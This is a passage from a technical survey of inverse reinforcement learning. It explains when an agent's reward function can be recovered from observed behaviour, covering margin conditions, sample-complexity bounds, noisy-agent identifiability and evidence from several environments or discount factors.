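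Requiring a margin makes the recovered reward robust to errors like this one, but does not guarantee that it is the true reward. In the environment where action $j$ leads to state $j$, the programme returns $(1,0,0)$ for the agent that always goes to state 1. This reward implies that the agent is indifferent between states 2 and 3, as the reward from Ng and Russell's method can.

### Why an error of up to half the margin is harmless

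Let $\eta$ be the largest absolute error in any entry of any $\hat F_{ai}$. For a given reward $R$, these errors change $F_{ai}\cdot R$ by at most $\eta\lVert R\rVert_1$, since each entry's error is multiplied by the corresponding reward. Komanduru and Honorio apply this bound twice.

First, it limits the size of the recovered reward $\hat R$. The reward $R^*$ has norm 1 and true gaps of at least $\beta$, so its estimated gaps are at least $\beta-\eta$. If $\eta<\beta$, then $R^*/(\beta-\eta)$ meets all the constraints of the programme. Its norm is $1/(\beta-\eta)$, and since $\hat R$ has the smallest norm of all rewards that meet the constraints,

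$$\lVert\hat R\rVert_1\le\frac{1}{\beta-\eta}.$$

Second, it limits how far the true gaps under $\hat R$ can fall below the estimated ones, which are at least 1:

$$F_{ai}\cdot\hat R\;\ge\;1-\eta\lVert\hat R\rVert_1\;\ge\;1-\frac{\eta}{\beta-\eta}\;=\;\frac{\beta-2\eta}{\beta-\eta}.$$

When $\eta\le\beta/2$, the right-hand side is non-negative, so the observed policy is optimal in the true environment under the recovered reward. When $\eta<\beta/2$, the observed policy is the only optimal policy. An error of $\beta/3$ still leaves a gap of at least one half.

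The middle expression doesn't contain β, which an observer usually doesn't know. If $\eta\lVert\hat R\rVert_1$ is below 1, the recovered reward is correct whatever β is. For this reason, Komanduru and Honorio recommend checking the norm of the solution. In the three-state example the norm is 6, so the observer can trust the reward as long as no entry is off by as much as $1/6$. A very large norm can mean that the programme is fitting errors in the estimates. The check still requires a bound on $\eta$, which has to be derived from the amount of data.

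### How much data this takes

An error in one transition probability affects the expected number of visits many steps later. If every estimated probability is within $\eta_P$ of the true one, Komanduru and Honorio show that

$$\eta\le2C\eta_P, \qquad\text{where}\qquad C=\frac{1+(n-1)\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor of $n$ appears because a row has $n$ entries and each of them may be wrong. Requiring $2C\eta_P$ to be at most $\beta/2$, and using a standard bound on how fast observed frequencies converge, they find that the method succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of samples $m$ satisfies

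$$m\ge\frac{64}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{C}{\beta}\Big)^2\log(4nk/\delta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the minimum probability of reaching any given state in one step from the starting state. Komanduru and Honorio summarise the bound as order $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$, which treats $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ as constants. But $\alpha$ is at most $1/n$, because the probabilities of reaching the $n$ states sum to 1, so the full expression grows at least as fast as $n^3\log(nk)$. The discount factor $\gamma$ has an even larger effect. For five states and the same $\beta$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the bound by about 70,000.

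The published version improves the result for sparse transitions. If each action can lead to at most $d$ different states, at most $d$ entries per row can be wrong, because observed frequencies always give impossible transitions zero probability. The bound is then of order $d^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$. On a 16-by-16 grid where each move can end in at most five squares, this replaces a factor of 65,536 with 25. These are upper bounds on what this method needs. The same researchers later proved a lower bound of order $n\log n$ for any method.

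The bound grows without limit as β approaches zero. The following example shows that problems with small β are hard, which the bound alone doesn't prove because a better method might need less data. There are two states, and $\gamma=0.5$. In state 1, action 1 stays and action 2 moves to state 2. In state 2, action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.501, and action 2 leads there with probability 0.5. The agent always takes action 1, which any reward with $R(1)>R(2)$ explains, and β is about 0.0013.

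If the probabilities in state 2 were swapped, the agent's choice there would require $R(2)\ge R(1)$, and only constant rewards would explain both choices. So the observer must determine which probability is larger. A difference of 0.001 is twice its standard error after about two million observations of each action in state 2. Halving the difference, which roughly halves β, quadruples that number. When the probabilities are equal, no finite sample can establish that neither is larger. Problems with equal probabilities lie on the boundary between the regimes described earlier, and Komanduru and Honorio treat them as the limit of separable problems as β goes to zero.

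### Tests on random environments

Komanduru and Honorio compared their method with Ng and Russell's on thirty random environments with 5 states and 5 actions and thirty with 7 states and 7 actions, all with $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta\approx0.0032$. Each action usually led to one of a few likely states and occasionally to any of the others. They checked that every environment was separable. They estimated the transitions from trajectories with random starting states and actions, and gave both methods the same estimates. A trial succeeded if the recovered reward made the observed policy optimal under the true transitions.

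Their method's success rate rose with the number of samples and reached 100% shortly after the sample size they had marked as sufficient. Ng and Russell's method succeeded far less often. They also tested environments with 10 states and 10 actions, and others whose transition rows were drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. The published version adds comparisons with several other methods and reports that theirs did better by the same criterion.

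The example with the reward $(1,-1,1)$ suggests why Ng and Russell's method did so badly. A gap of zero in the estimated environment can easily become negative in the true one, and a single negative gap makes the whole trial a failure. However, the zero reward would pass every trial. Komanduru and Honorio's constraints rule it out, so their results are not affected, but the success rate alone doesn't show that a method's rewards are useful. It also doesn't measure the size of a failure. A reward that falls slightly short of optimality in one state counts the same as one that is completely wrong, although the first might be perfectly adequate for imitation.

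The sample sizes are large for such small problems. Without constants, $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ is about 8 million for the 5-state environments and 19 million for the 7-state ones. With its constants, the theorem requires around 700 million samples in the 5-state case, even with $\delta=0.05$ and the most favourable $\alpha$. Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the environments were too small and asked for more realistic tasks, such as navigation or games. The experiments also hardly test how errors build up over long horizons, because with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.1$, a reward two steps ahead has a weight of only 0.01.

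### Continuous states

Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, extend the method to states that can take any value between $-1$ and 1. They write the transition densities and the reward as sums of basis functions, such as sines and cosines. The reward is then a list of coefficients, and each gap between actions is a function of the state. In their definition of separability, the coefficients have an L1 norm of 1 and the gap is at least β at every state. Since the norm applies to the coefficients and not to the reward, β depends on the choice of basis.

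A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the programme requires a gap of at least 1 only at the points of a grid, chosen so that every state is within a distance $c$ of some grid point. The gap may be smaller between grid points. If the gap changes by at most $\rho$ per unit of distance for a reward with coefficient norm 1, the earlier proof still works with one extra term, and the tolerable error falls from $\beta/2$ to $(\beta-c\rho)/2$. A finer grid brings the tolerable error back towards $\beta/2$.

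With $q$ basis functions, the required number of samples is of order

$$\frac{q^2}{(\beta-c\rho)^2}\log\frac{q}{\delta}.$$

The amount of data needed now grows faster as β shrinks, because leaving out the remaining basis functions introduces an error that must also be small relative to β. For sufficiently smooth transitions and a basis of sines and cosines, $q$ has to grow like $1/\sqrt\beta$, and the total number of samples is of order $\beta^{-3}\log(1/(\beta\delta))$. Halving β therefore requires about eight times as much data, compared with four times in the finite case.

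Dexter and colleagues tested this on random problems with three actions, $\gamma=0.7$ and polynomial transition densities. For one fixed problem with $1/\beta=26.5$, the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the failure rate, rose linearly with the number of samples divided by $q^2$, as the bound predicts. They also generated several problems with different values of β, estimating β for each by running the programme on the exact coefficients and taking 1 over the norm of the solution, and ran 160 trials at each sample size. The number of samples the method needed varied substantially with β, and they conclude that β is a good measure of a problem's intrinsic difficulty. That is plausible, but problems that differ in β also differ in other ways, and they did not estimate how fast the number of samples needed grows as β shrinks.

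The continuous definition also excludes many ordinary policies. For example, a driver might steer left when the car is too far to the right and right when it is too far to the left. If the effects of both actions vary smoothly with the car's position, so does the difference between their values. That difference changes sign where the driver switches actions, so it is zero there and no positive margin exists. Relabelling the driver's choice as action 1 everywhere is harmless with finitely many states, but here it makes the transitions of the relabelled actions jump at the switching point, which violates the smoothness assumptions. For smooth problems, separability therefore covers only agents that take the same action everywhere.

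### When a small error moves the whole set

Metelli and colleagues raise a more general objection in their study of problems with a fixed number of steps. They give three examples in which a common restriction on rewards makes the set of compatible rewards change abruptly after a small error in the transitions.

The first is the earlier state-only example. Suppose the agent's action leads to $s_+$ with probability 0.51 and otherwise to $s_-$, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If the observer estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51, this tiny error reverses the inferred inequality between $R(s_+)$ and $R(s_-)$.

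This doesn't contradict Komanduru and Honorio's theorem. The inequality vector for the choice is $(0.01,-0.01)$, so the largest margin β at unit norm is 0.01. The theorem allows an error of only half the margin, or 0.005, but the estimated vector is $(-0.01,0.01)$, which is off by 0.02 in each entry. Bringing the probabilities closer to 0.5 shrinks the error and β together, so the error never falls to half of β.

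When the error is small relative to β, the whole state-only set is stable. Consider rewards with entries between $-1$ and 1, and let $R$ be any reward in the true set. Its L1 norm is at most $n$, so its estimated gaps are at least $-n\eta$. Those of $R^*$ are at least $\beta-\eta$. The mixture $(1-t)R+tR^*$ therefore belongs to the estimated set if

$$t=\frac{n\eta}{\beta-\eta+n\eta}.$$

Each entry of the mixture differs from $R$ by at most $2t$, which goes to zero as $\eta$ does. The same argument works in the other direction, so each set lies close to the other. The distance between them depends on β, and the example shows that any guarantee for state-only rewards needs a quantity like β.

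In the second example, an agent acts twice and the rewards are the same at both steps. In its starting state, it takes action B at the first step and, if it is still there, action A at the second. Action A has reward 1, action B slightly less, and the other state 0.5. The agent has a reason to start with B if B makes it slightly more likely to stay in the starting state, where it can then take A. An observer who mistakenly thinks B makes staying slightly less likely has to explain the choice differently. Because the agent chooses A at the second step, A's reward must be at least as high as B's, so B can be the better first action only if the other state's reward is at least as high as A's. The closest reward function that satisfies this gives 0.75 to both A and the other state, a change of 0.25 however small the observer's error. This difficulty arises only when the agent's policy changes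 over time, which does not happen in the discounted problems that Komanduru and Honorio study.

In the third example, Metelli and colleagues require a margin directly, and the set disappears altogether. The observed action pays 1 immediately and the alternative pays $-1$. The observed action then leads with probability 0.51 to a state that pays 1 on each of the next 100 steps, and otherwise to one that pays $-1$ on each of them. The alternative leads to each state with probability 0.5. The observed action is ahead by 2 immediately and by another $0.01\times2\times100=2$ later, so its total lead is 4. If the observer estimates the probability as exactly 0.5, the later advantage vanishes. No reward between $-1$ and 1 can then give a lead of more than 2, and a required margin of 4 leaves no compatible reward. (Metelli and colleagues state the example with an estimate of 0.49. In that case, swapping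 the rewards of the two later states restores the lead of 4, but their proof uses 0.5, for which the conclusion is correct.)

The set becomes empty because the required margin is the largest that the true environment allows, which leaves no room for error. Komanduru and Honorio's programme doesn't have this problem because it doesn't bound the reward. When an estimated gap is too small, the solution can use a larger reward, and the observer can detect this from the larger norm. The example still shows how a small error can accumulate, since an error of 0.01 in one probability changes the expected number of visits by 1 over 100 steps. The factor of $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the sample bound reflects the same effect.

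Allowing rewards to depend on the action and the step, as Metelli and colleagues do, removes the need for a margin but makes the reward less useful. The small rewards for the observed action that keep the set stable are like the reward for taking action 1 in the two-state example, which failed when the environment changed.

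## What noisy behaviour reveals

Komanduru and Honorio have to assume a margin because an exactly optimal agent shows only which action it prefers, and not by how much. A noisy agent shows both. Take the logarithm of the entropy-regularised policy formula for two actions in the same state and subtract. The denominator is the same for both actions, so it cancels:

$$Q_\lambda(s,a)-Q_\lambda(s,b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}.$$

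Kang calls this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after two economists who built an estimation method on it in 1993.

### Why mistakes are informative

In a problem with one state and two actions, an observer might know that action 1 is better but not whether it is better by 1, 2 or 3. An exactly optimal agent takes action 1 every time in all three cases, so its policy doesn't reveal the size of the difference. A noisy agent with $\lambda=1$ takes action 1 with probability 0.73, 0.88 or 0.95 respectively, so its policy does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that there are such problems with arbitrarily many candidate rewards, where the noisy policy identifies the correct candidate and the optimal policy rules out none.

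Noisy behaviour also reveals how the agent ranks the options it likes less. In the environment where action $j$ leads to state $j$, an exactly optimal agent always goes to state 1 under both rewards $(1,0.9,0)$ and $(1,0,0.9)$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a noisy agent goes to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24 under $(1,0.9,0)$. Under $(1,0,0.9)$, the last two probabilities swap.

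Chan and colleagues tested the idea in 20 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. They drew the true reward from 64 candidates, simulated short trajectories and computed the exact posterior probability of each candidate. With 30-step trajectories, an observer who knew the agent's decision rule learned more from a noisy agent with $\lambda=0.1$ than from an optimal one. Their noisy agent values its future choices slightly differently from the entropy-regularised agent. Very noisy agents were less informative. Too little noise is also a problem with finite data, because mistakes become rare. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a gap of 1 between two actions, an agent picks the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices.

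Randomness helps only because it makes behaviour vary with the reward, and other departures from optimality can do the same. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with four equally likely rewards, so an observer could gain at most $\log 4\approx1.39$ nats of information about the reward. When the driver planned 7 steps ahead, it merged between two other cars whatever its reward, and the observer gained 0.004 nats. When it planned only 3 steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough, and the observer gained 0.70 nats.

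These gains require the right model of the agent. When the simulated observer treated biased agents as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior beliefs. For instance, a short-sighted agent may head for a small reward because it cannot see a larger one further away, and an observer that assumes noise concludes that the small reward is nearly as good. In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noise.

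### One reward for every value function

Differences between action values are not yet differences between rewards. An action value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, and the policy does not separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much this leaves open. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. There is exactly one reward for which $\pi$ is the entropy-regularised policy and $v$ is its value function:

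$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Econometricians use the same expression after fixing the value function with a reference action. Their derivation already shows that no other reward fits a given $\pi$ and $v$. The theorem adds that, without a reference action, any $v$ is possible.

It remains to check that this reward really produces $v$ and $\pi$. Put it into the right-hand side of the smoothed Bellman equation, with $v$ as the candidate value function. The terms in $\gamma$ cancel, and the result is

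$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\left(\frac{v(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a|s)}{\lambda}\right)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation. Kang shows that the equation has only one solution, since applying its right-hand side to two candidates shrinks the largest difference between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$. Hence $v$ is the agent's value function, and the policy formula returns $\pi$.

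The formula closely resembles the one that Metelli and colleagues derived for exactly optimal agents. In their formula, each unused action carries a penalty $\zeta(s,a)$ that can be any non-negative number. Here $-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ replaces the penalty, and the observer can calculate it. Noisy behaviour therefore determines all the penalties, and only the potential remains unknown.

A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. The reward has $nk$ entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves

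$$nk-n(k-1)=n$$

freedoms, one for each value $v(s)$. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, a noisy policy leaves 10 of the 40 dimensions open, whereas a deterministic optimal policy leaves all 40.

Cao and colleagues illustrated this using an example with 10 states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=1$. They gave an optimiser the exact policy and transitions and ran it from six random starting points. The learned reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. More data would not have helped, because the inputs were already exact. Real data add estimation error. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* bounds this error for one reward chosen from the compatible set.

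Some methods obscure this freedom by assuming that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the probability of its random transitions times the exponential of its total reward. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao and colleagues point out that this tacitly treats the agent as short-sighted, as if $v$ were constant. They give a counterexample in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The assumption makes trajectories through that state far more likely, which no policy could achieve. The agent actually chooses its actions uniformly at random, as it would under a constant reward.

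### The two-state agent

Suppose the two-state agent has reward $(2,0)$ and $\lambda=1$, with $\gamma=0.5$ as before. Both states offer the same choices afterwards, so their values differ by exactly the difference in reward, which is 2. Action 1 is ahead by $0.5\times2=1$, and the agent takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})\approx0.73$ in either state. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state can reverse the calculation:

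$$R(1)-R(2)=\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx2.$$

If the reward may also depend on the action, there are four unknowns and two observed probabilities, so $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ are free. Raising both by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward. The freedom that matters is the difference $d=v(1)-v(2)$. By Cao and colleagues' formula, the rewards for the two actions in either state differ by

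$$R(s,1)-R(s,2)=1-0.5\,d.$$

If $d=2$, both actions earn the same immediate reward, and the agent favours action 1 only because it leads to state 1, the more valuable state. If $d=0$, the states are equally valuable and action 1 earns 1 more in immediate reward than action 2. If $d=-2$, action 1 earns 2 more in immediate reward, which compensates for leading to the less valuable state. All three agents always take action 1 with probability 0.73, so telling them apart requires an assumption about the reward or evidence from another environment.

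### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward does not depend on the action, the formula must give the same result for every action in a state. Choose any action $b$ for comparison, and let $\log\pi_a$ be the vector of log-probabilities of action $a$ in each state. A state-only reward can explain the policy exactly when some $v$ satisfies

$$\gamma(P_a-P_b)\,v=\lambda\left(\log\pi_a-\log\pi_b\right)\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

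The $n(k-1)$ equations have only $n$ unknowns, so most policies don't fit any state-only reward. In the two-state environment, the left-hand side is the same in both states, so an agent with a state-only reward must take action 1 equally often in both. An agent that took it 73% of the time in state 1 and 60% in state 2 could not have such a reward. The observer can therefore test whether the reward depends only on the state. Allowing the reward to depend on the action as well removes this test, because every noisy policy then fits some reward. If the equations have no exact solution, Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares $v$, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

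When solutions exist, the difference $u$ between any two of them satisfies $(P_a-P_b)u=0$ for every $a$. Constant vectors always satisfy this equation, because transition probabilities sum to 1. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if no other vector satisfies it. This condition means that, for every non-constant function of the state, there is at least one state where the choice of action changes the function's expected value at the next step.

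In a deterministic environment, we can link two states whenever the agent can reach both in one step from some common state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. Cao and colleagues call such an environment reward-decomposable.

Periodic dynamics break the condition. Suppose a worker chooses between two activities each day and two each evening. The four activities are the states, and days always alternate with evenings. The links connect the daytime states to each other and the evening states to each other, but no daytime state to an evening one. Adding 1 to both daytime rewards and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from both evening rewards leaves the worker's behaviour unchanged, because after discounting, each daytime gain cancels against the loss in the following evening. The observer can learn which daytime activity the worker prefers, but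 not whether the worker prefers days to evenings.

With random transitions, links between all the states are not enough to identify the reward. Suppose that in each of three states, action 1 leads to state 2, while action 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. An agent with reward $(0,1,2)$ chooses between a certain 1 and an even gamble on 0 or 2, so it takes both actions equally often. So does an agent with reward $(0,0,0)$. If a third action led to state 1 for certain, the two agents would behave differently. Cao and colleagues' general remedy is to require that each state's actions give as many linearly independent next-state distributions as the state has possible next states. Whether the reward can be identified then depends on the links, as in the deterministic case.

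These conditions matter for adversarial IRL, an algorithm by Fu, Luo and Levine. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from a learner's, using a score of the form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the reward. Kang proves that $g$ matches the true reward up to a constant if the reward is state-only, the transitions are deterministic, the links connect all the states and training reaches an exact equilibrium. In a random environment, the score depends on which next state occurs, but the log-probability it has to match does not, so an exact match may be impossible. Replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value removes this mismatch but does not help with the gamble, where both rewards imply the same choices.

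### A fixed reward and a known deadline

Another way to close the gap is to observe an agent that makes only $T$ decisions, has the same reward at each of them and knows when it will stop. Its policy changes as the deadline approaches, because less and less of the future is left to care about. At the last decision nothing follows, so

$$\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a|s)=R(s,a)-v(s),$$

where $\pi_{T-1}$ is the policy at that decision and $v(s)$ is now the value of having one decision left in state $s$. The final choices therefore reveal how the immediate rewards differ between actions.

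When the two-state agent makes only two decisions, again with $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, its behaviour can separate two explanations that an infinite record cannot. If the agent is rewarded for being in state 1, with reward $(2,0)$, it takes action 1 with probability 0.73 at the first decision and 0.5 at the second, because where the action leads no longer matters. If it instead gets a reward of 1 for taking action 1, the probability is 0.73 both times.

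The final choices leave the $n$ numbers $v(s)$ unknown, and the earlier choices can supply them. Cao and colleagues start from a known initial state $s_0$ and follow any fixed sequence of actions to the deadline. Working through the Bellman equation step by step, they get

$$V_0(s_0)=N\cdot v+\text{terms the observer can calculate},$$

where $V_0(s_0)$ is the agent's value at the start and $N$ lists the expected discounted visits to each state under that sequence. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so any two sequences with different visits give a linear equation for $v$. Two conditions ensure that there are enough equations:

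- **Full access.** If the agent chose its actions at random, it could be in any of the $n$ states when it makes its last decision.
- **Full action rank.** Among the vectors $N$ for all possible action sequences, $n$ are linearly independent.

Full access and full action rank together identify the reward up to a constant. The constant remains because the total number of discounted visits is the same for every sequence. Cao and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is larger than a constant with full access but not full action rank. If the agent also receives a terminal reward, the observer has to know it. The observer also needs many episodes, since each one shows only one choice for each number of steps remaining.

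Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which $A$ leads to $B$ or $C$, $B$ leads to $A$, and $C$ leads to $B$. Over seven decisions starting in $A$, with $\gamma=1$, the agent can visit $(A,B,C)$ $(3,2,2)$, $(3,3,1)$ or $(4,3,0)$ times. These vectors are linearly independent, so the reward is identifiable. With an infinite horizon and discounting, even a state-only reward would not be identifiable, because no state leads directly to both $A$ and another state. We could add 1 to the reward in $B$ and subtract $1/\gamma$ from the reward in $A$, and the changes would cancel because $B$ always leads to $A$. With a deadline they may not cancel, because the agent's earlier choices determine whether the deadline falls between the visit to $B$ and the return to $A$.

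For deterministic environments, *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simpler test. It uses a graph with a node for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can directly follow another. When every node can be reached from every other, some horizon identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. In an aperiodic graph, there is a number of steps $T_0$ after which the agent could be at any node, and any horizon of at least $2T_0$ is long enough. An existing algorithm checks whether the graph is aperiodic in time proportional to the number of arrows.

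The proof has two stages. In the paper's model, which does not discount the entropy bonus, the probability of a path from a given start is proportional to the exponential of its total discounted reward. The observer can therefore work out the differences in total discounted reward between paths from the same start, which the paper calls weak identifiability. Aperiodicity then guarantees enough different paths to solve for the rewards of individual state-action pairs, which is strong identifiability.

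A single action that leaves the agent where it is creates a cycle of length 1 and makes the graph aperiodic. The paper therefore advises a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. This advice depends on the finite-horizon model, in which the mouse knows when the trial will end and adjusts its choices accordingly. If it does not, its policy is the same at every step, and the observer again has $n$ unknown values.

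The worker who alternates between days and evenings fails this test because every cycle has even length. A deadline doesn't help, since all plans from a given start contain the same number of days and the same number of evenings. Uniformly random transitions give full access but not full action rank, because every action sequence produces the same expected visits. The observer then learns which actions the agent likes in each state but cannot compare rewards between states.

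Checking full action rank directly requires going through every action sequence, and with 4 actions and 15 decisions there are more than a billion. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, avoid this by treating the rewards and the values at every step as unknowns in one linear system. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rewards in any two solutions differ only by a constant. On a grid of 25 cells, the system has at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns. The test also works when transitions are random.

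They tried the test on 5-by-5 grids in which each move had a 10% chance of going astray, possibly leaving the agent in the same cell. The reward was identifiable on the open grid, but not when the agent could no longer stay put. The dynamics are then periodic, because the agent alternates between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Barriers could also make rewards unidentifiable. When the agent started inside a strip that it could leave but not re-enter, the rewards in the strip were not identifiable. The same happened along a wall that forced the agent to walk up one side of the grid first.

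Prior knowledge about the reward can fix such failures. In the grid with the wall, Shehab and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of the distances to a burger joint and a charging station. This assumption made the reward identifiable for all four placements they tried. For three of them, it even fixed the additive constant, because no weighted sum of the two distances is constant.

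If the reward can change at every step, a deadline no longer helps, because each step has its own rewards and its own $n$ free values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, replace the assumption of a fixed reward with a preference for one that changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain the choices in it. They prove that this produces the fewest possible changes, so the agent's true reward changes at least that many times.

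### What the noise level contributes

These results all assume that the observer knows $\lambda$. Scaling $\lambda$ and the reward by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged, so assuming a different $\lambda$ only rescales the set of compatible rewards. For the two-state agent with a state-only reward, assuming $\lambda=1$ gives a reward difference of 2, and $\lambda=3$ gives 6.

Ratios of reward differences do not depend on $\lambda$, so an observer can calculate them without knowing how noisy the agent is. If the agent's reward depends only on the state, an observer who sees it go to three states with probabilities 0.39, 0.37 and 0.24 can infer that the reward gap between states 1 and 2 is a tenth of the gap between states 1 and 3.

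The value of $\lambda$ sets the unit in which rewards are measured. Economists who set $\lambda$ to 1 measure rewards relative to the random shocks in their model, which then have a standard deviation of about 1.28. A known payoff can provide the unit instead. If the observer knows that state 1 pays the two-state agent £2 more than state 2, and that the agent cares about nothing else, a probability of 0.73 implies that $\lambda$ is £1.

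The unit matters when an observer compares agents, since the one that makes fewer mistakes may have stronger preferences or just less noise. The same doubt can arise about a single agent if its noise varies between states. A state-only reward could still explain the agent that took action 1 with probability 0.73 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, if that agent is about 2.5 times as noisy in state 2, perhaps because it is tired or distracted there.

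## Evidence from several environments, discount rates and demonstrators

A noisy agent's policy determines its reward function only up to one unknown number per state, because an observer cannot tell whether the agent favours an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to. Observing an agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or different transitions can separate the two.

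In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, three agents with different rewards all took action 1 with probability 0.73. If all three start discounting at 0.9 instead, they no longer behave alike:

| Reward | Probability of action 1 at $\gamma=0.5$ | At $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for being in state 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 1 for taking action 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 for taking action 1, $-2$ for being in state 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

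When the future counts for more, the agent that likes state 1 cares more about getting there, the agent that likes action 1 doesn't change, and the agent that dislikes state 1 becomes more reluctant to go there.

### Two policies, one reward

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take two noisy agents with the same reward and the same $\lambda$. One has discount factor $\gamma$, transitions $P$, policy $\pi$ and value function $v$, and the other has $\tilde\gamma$, $\tilde P$, $\tilde\pi$ and $\tilde v$. The formula for a noisy agent's reward applies to each of them, and both versions must give the same $R(s,a)$. Setting them equal gives

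$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)v(s')-\tilde v(s)+\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'|s,a)\tilde v(s')=\lambda\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The observer knows the right-hand side, so these are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. If they have two different solutions, the differences between them, $w$ for the first agent and $\tilde w$ for the second, satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'|s,a)\tilde w(s')\qquad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

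Suitable pairs of constants always satisfy this equation. Cao and colleagues call the two problems value-distinguishing if, in every solution, at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. If $w$ is a constant $c$, the observer knows $v$ up to $c$, and the formula gives the reward up to the constant $(1-\gamma)c$. If $\tilde w$ is constant instead, the same argument works with the second agent's formula. Two value-distinguishing problems therefore determine the shared reward, if one exists, up to a constant (their Theorem 2).

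We can check the condition for the two-state example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. Action $a$ leads to state $a$, so the equation becomes

$$w(s)-0.5\,w(a)=\tilde w(s)-0.9\,\tilde w(a).$$

Subtracting the equation for $s=2$ from the one for $s=1$ gives $w(1)-w(2)=\tilde w(1)-\tilde w(2)$. Subtracting the equations for the two actions gives $0.5\,(w(1)-w(2))=0.9\,(\tilde w(1)-\tilde w(2))$. Both can hold only if the differences are zero, so $w$ and $\tilde w$ are constant. The two policies therefore determine all four entries of the state-action reward up to one constant.

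Changing where the actions lead works as well as changing the discount factor. If the discount factor stays at 0.5 but the actions swap destinations, the 0.9 in the last equation becomes $-0.5$, and again only constants remain. An observer who sees the agent before and after the swap no longer has to assume that rewards depend only on the state.

The four equations in the example determine only three quantities, so one equation is left as a check. The log-odds of action 1 may differ between states 1 and 2, but they must differ by the same amount at both discount factors. If they don't, no single reward explains both agents.

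### When the second observation is too similar

The theorem assumes exact policies. With estimated ones, the two problems have to differ by a comfortable amount. When the two-state agent behaves the same way in both states, as in the table, the value difference is

$$v(1)-v(2)=\frac{\lambda\,(\tilde\ell-\ell)}{\tilde\gamma-\gamma},$$

where $\ell$ and $\tilde\ell$ are the log-odds of action 1 at the two discount factors. Any error in the log-odds is divided by $\tilde\gamma-\gamma$. With factors of 0.5 and 0.51, the agent that likes state 1 takes action 1 with probability 0.731 and then 0.735. If the second estimate is too low by 0.004, the observer concludes that the agent likes action 1 and has no preference between the states. About 80 choices at each discount factor are enough to make the change in frequency twice its standard error when the factors are 0.5 and 0.9. With 0.5 and 0.51,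 it takes about 100,000.

For larger problems, Cao and colleagues suggest checking the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because shifting the values by constants doesn't affect the policies. If the second smallest is tiny compared with the largest, some non-constant change in the values barely affects the policies, and small errors in the policies can produce large errors in the reward.

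### A rank test

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly because it refers to all functions of the state. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent condition on the rank of a matrix. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

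$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_1 & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_1\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma P_k & I-\tilde\gamma\tilde P_k\end{pmatrix}=2n-1.$$

The matrix has $2n$ columns, one for each unknown value. The required rank is $2n-1$ because the reward can be identified only up to a constant. Each further environment adds $n$ columns and raises the required rank by $n$.

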